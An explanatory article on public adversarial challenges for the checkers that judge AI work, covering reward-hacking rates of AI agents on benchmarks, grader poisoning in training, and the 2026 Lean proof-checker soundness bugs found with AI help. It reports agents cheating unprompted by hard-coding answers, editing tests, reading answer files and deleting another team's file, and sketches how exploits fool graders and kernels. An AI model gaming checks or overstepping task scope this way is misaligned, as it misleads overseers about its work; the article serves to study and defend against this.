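# Standing adversarial challenges for the tools that check AI work

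## What are the tools that check AI work, and why invite people to break them?

A checker is a program that automatically accepts or rejects a piece of work. Mathematicians use checkers to confirm proofs, programmers use them to test code, and AI developers use them to score and train their models. AI systems now produce far more proofs, code and text than people can read, so automatic checking is often the only inspection a piece of AI work gets. A standing adversarial challenge is an ongoing public invitation for people and their AI agents to find wrong work that a checker accepts. The maintainers offer money or credit to whoever succeeds, and they try to fix each flaw before anyone relies on a bad result.

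### Proofs, tests and rubrics

A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, decides whether a formal proof, written in a language with exact rules, follows from its premises. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author takes the numbers 2a and 2b, gives a + b as the number whose double is their sum, and justifies each step. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement, and such bugs came to light in Lean in 2026. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that even a flawless kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, a theorem about every whole number that is both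 above 10 and below 5 is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers.

A grader is a checker that scores an AI's work on a task. For code, the usual grader is a set of tests. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader runs the program on three lists and compares the output with the right answers. A program that contains only those three answers also passes, even though it can't sort any other list. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) built around this weakness. Agents in it can easily copy the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. Established coding benchmarks also contain hackable tasks.

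A learned grader is a trained model, usually a language model that reads the work and applies a rubric. It can mark an essay or a piece of medical advice, for which nobody can write a complete set of tests. It can also accept a correct answer written in a different form. If the answer key has "1/2" and the response is "0.5", a program that compares characters may reject the response, while a language model will usually treat them as equal. This flexibility also leaves the grader open to attack. In one attack that Gupta and Joshi collect, language models approved a response consisting of a single colon.

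More convenient checkers tend to be less trustworthy. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares about 150 checkers for robot behaviour and finds that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it is given, the less a high score reveals about the task. Robots are a hard case because a checker must infer success from imperfect sensors, but replacing an expert reader with a language model involves a similar trade-off.

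### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

A checker can pass work that is wrong (a false accept) or fail work that is right (a false reject). The balance between these errors varies a good deal from checker to checker. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

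An exploit is a way of causing a false accept on purpose. Reward hacking is broader and includes any case where an AI earns a high score through an exploit or a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Looking up a published answer is reward hacking even if the grader has no bug.

Error rates like those above are measured on a fixed collection of answers. They show how well a checker works when the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes. They are much less informative about how well it works against an optimizer, which here means an AI system or a training process that searches for whatever output the checker scores highest.

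Some arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and let n be the number of different wrong answers that somebody submits. If each has the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that a random wrong answer passes, is 1 in 10,000, then the chance that at least one of 10,000 different wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 30,000 wrong answers, it rises to 95%. Lowering p to 1 in a million cuts the chance for 10,000 tries to about 1%, but a million tries bring it back to 63%. A person submitting homework would not realistically make that many tries, but a program that generates answers all day could.

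The formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Most checkers give the same verdict on the same file every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help, and ten thousand near-copies amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent tries. But an optimizer rarely picks its attempts at random, which can make the estimate too low. It can read the checker's code if it has access, keep the variants that came closest to passing, and concentrate on unusual cases that honest mistakes never reach. Once the optimizer finds an exploit, it can reuse it on every task with the same flaw, and the checker's average error rate on ordinary answers no longer matters.

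### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its 17 benchmarks. The benchmark for reward hacking covers 20 models running as agents, which carry out tasks through tools such as a command line. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives a selection of the results, supplemented from two news reports, *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

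| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

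Sampling error cannot explain the large gap between the top and bottom models, but it could explain some of the order near the top, where Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark also counts more than fooling a grader as cheating. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which is bad conduct but hardly an attack on a checker. A model's rate also depends on the task. Thaman found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to reach.

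Government testers have seen the same behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or takes a forbidden action. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's cybersecurity tests, lists rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

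Evidence from outside the laboratory is less rigorous. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, under the heading *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has gathered 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. These reports show that ordinary users encounter the problem, but they are unverified and can't be used to estimate how common it is.

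### What an exploit does to scores and to training

Undetected cheating inflates benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. All but one cheated, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer files in the test system. Some models' scores were as much as five times too high. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the most common form of cheating "solution contamination", in which the agent uses information that the task's designers never meant it to have. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security exercises. The two audits looked at different models and counted different things,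 but such a wide gap suggests that a benchmark's owners can easily believe it is sound when it is not.

Telling the models not to cheat only partly worked. Kouremetis's strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before it.

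The damage can compound in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer with others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard question, and one happens to exploit a flaw in the grader. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The answer that exploited the flaw therefore gets a weight of about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4 each. Training pushes the model strongly towards the exploit, just as it would towards a correct answer, because the adjustment depends only on the reward.

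Gupta and Joshi conclude that this ability to trigger an error matters more than how often the grader errs. They describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in an arithmetic grader so that it would pass wrong responses containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Random errors did far less harm in an experiment by Lv, who reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the noise. The two experiments used different tasks, so the sizes of their effects are not strictly comparable. Most of the evidence also comes from one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, which was used in 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey. Still, unplanted flaws have produced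 the same collapse. In one training run with a language-model grader that tended to reward solemn openings, 94% of the model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:".

Catching cheats may not be enough if the flaw they exploit stays in place. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents working in teams. In the first round, 33% cheated after hearing that work which passed the visible tests would count. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Rejecting one piece of work leaves the method available to every agent that has seen it, which is a good argument for repairing the checker.

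### Bounties, contests and arenas

Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it. Wan and colleagues list the ways researchers test a checker: comparing its verdicts with human labels, training a robot on its scores and watching how the robot performs, or searching for inputs that it scores wrongly. Adversarial challenges open the search for such inputs to the public, in three formats.

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw that someone reports. It has no closing date or ranking, and the maintainers owe nothing until a report arrives.

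A break-it contest is a public, time-limited competition to defeat a stated target. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the British institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025, in which participants tried to make 22 language models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. They made 1.8 million attempts, succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes. The contest targeted models' safeguards rather than graders, but graders can be tested in much the same format, with organizers stating the target, defining what counts as a break and paying for breaks.

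An arena is a permanent public site that runs attacks and checkers against each other and shows the results. Gray Swan's own Arena comes close, again with models as the targets. It has held 19 challenges since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes, according to the company's tracker. In the November 2026 challenge, 0.3% of attempts broke the most robust model and 11.4% broke the weakest. By the formula above, again assuming independent attempts, about a thousand attempts at 0.3% give a 95% chance of at least one break.

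Any of these is *standing* if the invitation lasts as long as people rely on the target. Maintainers add features to checkers, rewrite old parts and swap one grading model for another, while the optimizers working against the checkers also improve. A single contest tests one version against the attackers active at the time. It becomes a standing challenge if the organisers repeat it for new versions and include the old attacks each time.

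In all three formats, a successful attack should lead to the same steps. In the earlier example of the grader for sorting programs, an attacker submits a program that returns an object instead of a list. The object's comparison rule has been altered so that it counts as equal to anything. The grader compares the object with the right answer, gets a match on every test, and passes the program. The attacker then sends the maintainers the program, the grader's version number and a list that the program fails to sort.

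The maintainers then triage the report, which means deciding whether it is valid, a duplicate or worthless. They run the program on a clean copy of the grader, confirm that it passes even though it does not sort, and check whether anyone has reported the same trick before.

The maintainers then harden the grader, which means changing it so that known and related exploits fail while correct work still passes. It is better to make each program write its result as plain text, which the grader reads in a separate process, so that no doctored comparison can reach the grader. A rule against this one object would stop this attacker but leave many variants open. Any such change may cause new false rejects (a correct program might print its list with different spacing), so the maintainers also rerun a stock of correct programs. Repairs like these need not reduce performance. Thaman's *Reward Hacking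 Benchmark* reports that simple hardening of the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, without lowering the models' success at the tasks.

The maintainers add the attack to a permanent regression suite, a collection of old exploits that they run against the grader after every change. Otherwise, someone who has never heard of the attack could rewrite the grader two years later and reintroduce the vulnerability.

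Finally, the maintainers publish a description of the flaw, credit the finder and name the affected versions, so that anyone who relied on one can recheck the work it accepted. Under coordinated disclosure, a custom from software security, the finder tells the maintainers first and the public only after a fix or an agreed deadline.

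## What happened when AI was turned on proof checkers in 2026?

Proof checkers are the strictest tools for checking AI work, but in 2026 people using AI models found several ways to make one of them, Lean, accept proofs of false statements. One false proof also passed a second, independently written checker. Lean's developers fixed the flaws quickly, and in October they began shipping checkers that come with mathematical proofs of their own reliability.

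### How Lean checks a proof

Lean users rarely write out every step of a proof. They type short commands, such as one that simplifies both sides of an equation, and Lean's front end expands them into a proof term, a complete record of the reasoning. Through metaprogramming, users can also extend the front end with their own programs, which run while Lean reads the file. The front end is too large and changes too often for anyone to guarantee that it is correct, but nobody needs to, because the kernel checks every finished term and should reject a bad one wherever it came from.

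Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so its kernel checks a proof by confirming that the value has the stated type. A compiler does much the same when it confirms that a program passes a number to a function that needs one. Many soundness bugs occur because the kernel fails to check part of a term this way.

The worst result of such a bug is an accepted proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof, because every other statement follows from it. If a checker accepts both P and not-P, any statement Q can be proved. "P or Q" is true because P is true, and not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. Anyone with an accepted proof of False can therefore add a few lines and prove the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or the safety of a program that crashes. An AI that found such a proof during training could get full marks on every theorem the checker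 scores.

Checking proofs with a second kernel, written by somebody else, is a natural precaution. Chris Bailey wrote one, nanoda, in the programming language Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. An export tool writes Lean's proof terms to a text file that these programs can read.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. The check marks in Lean's editor are enough for everyday honest work, but the manual recommends a separate tool, Comparator, for proofs that may be malicious.

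Comparator's documentation (Reservoir, *Comparator*) describes how the tool checks a proof. The person who wants a proof writes a challenge file containing the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. The solver sends back a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, which restricts what the solver's programs can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as text. It then confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical in the two files, and that the proof assumes only permitted axioms. Finally, it sends the whole solution through Lean's kernel. Users can also run the solution through nanoda, a second kernel, so that the guarantee requires only one of the two kernels to be correct instead of depending on Lean's alone.

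Comparator can accept trivial solutions to tasks that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver must supply an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The solver can give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so according to its documentation, a person or another program should review every solution to a task of this kind.

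### A negative natural number and a leftover assumption

A false proof from January 2026 shows why Comparator exports everything as text. James Hanson posted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 20 lines long, on the Lean community's forum (Hanson 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). It relabelled −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, although natural numbers cannot be negative. The kernel uses fast built-in code for arithmetic on natural numbers, and that code mishandled the malformed number. As a result, the kernel accepted both that the number was not at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and that it was not greater, which is a contradiction.

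The proof passed two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, which read Lean's compiled files into memory. It failed in Comparator because the export tool wrote the malformed number as 4,294,967,296, an ordinary number with no contradiction in it. SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix within six hours of Hanson's post. Henrik Böving, who worked on Comparator, said in the same discussion that the tool was meant to stop exactly this kind of attack. He thought similar attacks would work on any checker that loads compiled files, and suspected the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant, could be exploited in a similar way.

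Hanson had worked out the trick from simpler examples. By July, people were finding such flaws with AI models. Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed in a release on July 22. The bug involved free variables, which are names left over from an unfinished argument. A proof may temporarily assume that h is a proof of P, but if h remains in the finished result, an unproved assumption is being treated as a fact. The kernel already rejected leftover variables in theorems and ordinary definitions, but not in opaque declarations, which are definitions whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

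The release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), play down the danger. To use the bug, an attacker had to run a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later, on July 25, Ramana Kumar published a false proof that did get past Comparator. Written with AI assistance, it looked like a complete Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which nobody has settled, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda.

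*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the proof to two unrelated flaws, one in each program. The flaw in Lean's kernel concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values, and it is nested if it appears inside a container, such as a list, in its own definition. A family tree is an example, since each person in it has a list of children and each child is the root of a smaller tree.

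To process such a definition, the kernel makes a temporary copy of the container for that particular use, here a "list of trees", and checks the copy. This works when the container's parameters appear in its contents. A list's parameter is the type of its elements, so checking the copied list also checks the parameter. But a container can have a phantom parameter, which doesn't appear in its contents, such as the label "euros" on a box that holds only a number. The kernel's copy of such a container left out the phantom parameter, so the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove False.

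The front end checks these parameters and rejects the bad definition. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to bypass the front end and send the definition directly to the kernel.

nanoda did check the parameter, so the proof needed something there that nanoda would accept. It used a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a record. The old version of nanoda did not verify that the record type named in a projection matched the record it was applied to. To see the danger, imagine a record type C whose first field would be a proof of False, and another type W whose first field is just a number. Nobody can build a value of type C. But if a checker lets someone take a W and read its first field as though it were a C, the number is treated as a proof of False. The expression hidden in the phantom parameter relied on this kind of confusion, so Lean's kernel never looked at it and nanoda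 looked at it and passed it.

Accounts differ on whether Lean's own kernel also had the projection flaw. De Moura describes it as a bug in nanoda. A security advisory, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, says that Lean's kernel also failed to compare the two types. Lean's August release gives the advisory some support because it added a type-name check when the kernel compares two projections, but the developers listed this as a precaution, not a soundness fix. According to the advisory, the published exploit also padded two expressions until their hashes (short numerical fingerprints) collided, which defeated the kernel's system for reusing earlier results. VulnCheck rated the bug's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10.

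On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The short version contained nothing about Collatz, which made the problem much easier to diagnose. De Moura's team proposed a fix an hour after the report and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. The release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. The sandbox confined the metaprogram, but the bad definition survived the export to text, and Comparator's copy of the kernel then made the same mistake.

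A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw and Bailey's project had fixed it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had just become strong enough to find bugs of this kind.

Kumar also had a commercial reason to publish. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the false proof was part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival proof checker called Candle. The post adds that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's Claude, could tell it was cheating.

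Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming to prevent such attacks. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write a compiled file directly or alter the computer's memory, both of which bypass the front end. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

### Further flaws inside the kernel and outside it

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel for flaws with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura's postmortem lists six repairs from this search. The August 10 release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), state how serious each flaw was and whether it affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel.

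| What was wrong | Found by | Soundness bug? | Affected Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables in opaque declarations | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No |
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes | Yes |
| Other gaps in the checks for leftover variables | Selsam's search | Possibly | No |
| Inconsistent level parameters in recursive definitions | Selsam's search | None known | – |
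| A flaw in the module system | Selsam's search | Yes | No |
| Failure to recognise some types as statements | Selsam's search | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete simplification of levels in inductive types | Selsam's search | No | – |
| Clashes with names the kernel uses internally | Selsam's search | Yes | No |

The most serious flaw Selsam's search found was a failure to recognise some types as statements. Lean sorts types into levels and reserves level 0 for statements. A level can be written as a formula such as imax(a, b), which equals 0 when b is 0 and otherwise equals the larger of a and b, so a type can be at level 0 even if its level isn't written as 0. This matters because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. If a kernel treated a statement as ordinary data, someone might store 0 in one "proof" and 1 in another. Lean would still count the two proofs as equal, so that person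 could prove that 0 equals 1.

The search for bugs continued after the August 1 postmortem, and the developers published a second on August 24. Breitner recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, the other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

A later discovery involved Lean's compiler but not its kernel. The security company Trail of Bits was testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6 when it found a mismatch in how Lean slices text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that, for a one-byte slice at an enormously distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled program returned the whole original string. Lean has an optional command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as part of a proof, so Trail of Bits could combine the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. From that, it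 "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem.

The editor showed its usual check marks beside the result. But Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra axiom for trusting the compiler. If Comparator were set to permit only Lean's three standard axioms, it would reject the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

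### Does a second checker catch anything?

The Collatz proof passed two kernels, which raised doubts about the value of a second one. Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that the main kernel missed. Paulson works on Isabelle, a proof assistant that normally keeps no proof terms for a second program to read. He compared storing them to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

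De Moura in effect replied two days later in the postmortem, writing that nanoda caught all the flaws from Selsam's search and that the Collatz proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. On this view, independent checking still works as long as users keep both programs up to date.

De Moura's list is weaker evidence than it first appears. Two of the six flaws were not known to endanger soundness. Three more, including the one marked as only possibly a soundness bug, did not affect Comparator users even with Lean's own kernel, because exporting the proof and rechecking it in a clean process was enough protection. A second kernel added little in those cases. The sixth flaw was the failure to recognise some types as statements. The bad proof survived the export, and Lean's kernel accepted it but nanoda rejected it, so Comparator users were safe only if they ran nanoda as well as the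 official kernel.

The Collatz case supports both sides. The outdated version of nanoda used on the day failed to reject the proof, but the version available when Kumar published would have rejected it. Paulson wrote before de Moura had explained this. On the other hand, lean4lean had the same phantom-parameter bug as Lean's kernel, because Carneiro had copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types.

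*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes an older case, in which trying to prove the second kernel correct exposed a soundness bug in the first. Lean's developers then fixed the bug. Carneiro found it by studying the code, so the case does not quite contradict Paulson, who was talking about catching a bad proof by running a checker.

Paulson's claim, read narrowly, has held up. No second kernel exposed a false proof that people had believed in any of these cases. In Selsam's search, the AI found the flaws first, and nanoda turned out to reject them. But a second kernel is useful if it would stop an attack, even one nobody has yet tried in earnest, and the misclassified statements show that nanoda would have stopped at least one attack.

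Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle follows a design from the 1970s in which "theorem" is a protected type of data, and only a few basic inference rules can create one. Isabelle's developers build recursive functions and inductive types from simpler axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean puts inductive types in the kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems, and says deriving everything from basic axioms is laborious.

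Lean's history supports Paulson's point. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its entire release history. Lean 4 added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, and these features brought soundness bugs. The 2026 attacks targeted the same features. Hanson's proof exploited the fast arithmetic, and Kumar's combined a nested type with a projection.

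### Kernels with proofs of their own

Breitner, who was on leave when the Collatz proof appeared, had concluded that the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he worked toward one with Claude. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify the checker nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Whenever nanoda replaced one expression with another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use.

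Breitner salvaged part of the work by turning it into a tool that builds every kind of Lean inductive type from five basic ones, with proofs that the results behave as they should. This is close to what Paulson had recommended, and an AI did much of the work.

The checker that followed, con-leche, needs no new proof for each step because its proof covers the whole program in advance. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each value of the type to a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. This rules out every programming mistake of the kind Kumar exploited,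 including undiscovered ones.

Even with the proof, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib. It checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

The theorem still assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so an undiscovered bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. This is unlikely to have happened by accident, since the kernel flaws found in July all required someone to construct a bad term with a metaprogram. Other kernels can also recheck the proof.

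The theorem covers the algorithm in con-leche, the program Claude wrote, but not the machine code that a computer runs, so Lean's compiler or runtime could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so exactly the same error is unlikely to affect both programs.

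Both kernels came with Lean 4.35.0 in October 2026, along with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down official kernel. `lake check --paranoid` also runs the four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic that the kernel has to implement, which partly addresses Paulson's second criticism.

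Verified kernels do not help when a theorem is stated wrongly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Large proofs also remain hard to check, even with verified kernels. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it before succeeding on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A more recent project has over 50 million lines. De Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size, so the longest AI-written proofs, which are the hardest for people to read, are also the hardest to check repeatedly.

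When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche, one of the new kernels, to check it.

### Has an AI attacked Lean without being asked?

People went looking for every flaw described here. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, and that the apparent exceptions were publicity stunts. He calls the worry about sneaky agents theoretical, but he thought the bugs were urgent enough to spend months on con-leche.

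His observation carries weight because he works on Lean and follows its community closely, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies, where models may attempt millions of proofs in training that no outsider sees. Max, who co-wrote the LessWrong post under that name, wonders whether some of the bugs that OpenAI reported were found when a model cheated in training. Max offers no evidence for this, and de Moura describes a deliberate search. But Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents do cheat unprompted on coding and cybersecurity tasks. Agents may refrain from exploiting a kernel mainly because an exploit is harder to find than a proof.

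Max has bet his co-author, Thomas, $256 that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, and that at least two experienced Lean programmers will need 48 hours or more to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI models to exploit them. But he is betting that experts will notice in time, because an exploit has to leave traces in the exported file, which they can examine without running any of the attacker's code. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz proof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source.

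## What counts as a break, and who or what decides?

An adversarial challenge needs terms as precise as those in Max and Thomas's bet about Comparator. Before anyone attacks, the organisers should state what the target is, what an attacker may do, and how they will decide whether an attack worked.

Maintainers who have not said in advance what counts as a break will have to argue it out with each finder after the work is done, as two of the attacks on Lean show. Hulin's leftover-variable bug was a soundness bug in the kernel but did not affect Comparator, so it would earn a payment under a bounty on the kernel's code but not under one on Comparator. The Trail of Bits "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem got past the editor's check marks but left an extra axiom that any careful user could see.

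How a challenge judges entries also limits how many it can handle. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google had stopped taking vulnerability reports about its open-source products because invalid AI-generated ones had overwhelmed the reviewers. An AI model can write a plausible report in a minute, but an expert may need hours to refute it. Four existing challenges try to limit this reviewing work in different ways.

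### Proofs with known answers: the Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, which Joachim Breitner announced in January 2026, runs many Lean checkers on the same set of tests. Each test is an exported proof labeled valid, invalid or corner case. A checker can accept the proof, reject it or decline to answer, and a crash or a timeout counts as declining.

The type of input a challenge accepts determines what an attacker can do. When the arena opened, Jason Rute asked whether it would take Lean source code, compiled files or exported proofs, since some forms are easier to hack. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, replied that it took only exported proofs, and called the result "a nice safe walled garden". Attackers can put anything in the exported text file, but none of their code runs, so a checker only has to decide whether the file contains a valid proof. Hanson's negative number worked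 only in compiled files, so it would not count as a break here. Rute suggested a similar site for complete tools such as Comparator, where attackers could also try to remove the theorem they were supposed to prove or alter files on the computer. Breitner preferred to keep the two problems separate.

The arena had five checkers on February 25 and 36 on November 28, although some are variants of one program. People have written them in Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX, a typesetting language. By November the arena had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases. Lean's results page ranks the checkers by fewest false accepts, then fewest false rejects, then time taken to check Mathlib, then fewest declined tests. The table shows seven of the checkers.

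| Rank | Checker | False accepts | False rejects | Declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nano-lean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| 13 | con-leche | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Official kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 minutes |
| 24 | mini | 0 | 0 | 66 | Not completed |
| 26 | lean4lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40 minutes |
| 31 | canonical-min | 2 | 64 | 103 | Not completed |
| 33 | rpylean | 4 | 0 | 2 | 96 seconds |

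Ranking checkers by false accepts first gives odd results in the lower half. The checker canonical-min rejected 64 valid proofs and could not check Mathlib, yet it ranks above rpylean, which rejected no valid proofs and checked Mathlib in 96 seconds. This order makes sense if the proofs may come from an AI that looks for exploits, but it makes less sense for a mathematician checking an honest proof.

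The ranking is also lenient towards checkers that decline tests. The mini kernel declined 66 of the 247 scored tests and still ranks above lean4lean, which answered all 247 but wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. A program that declined every test would also rank above lean4lean.

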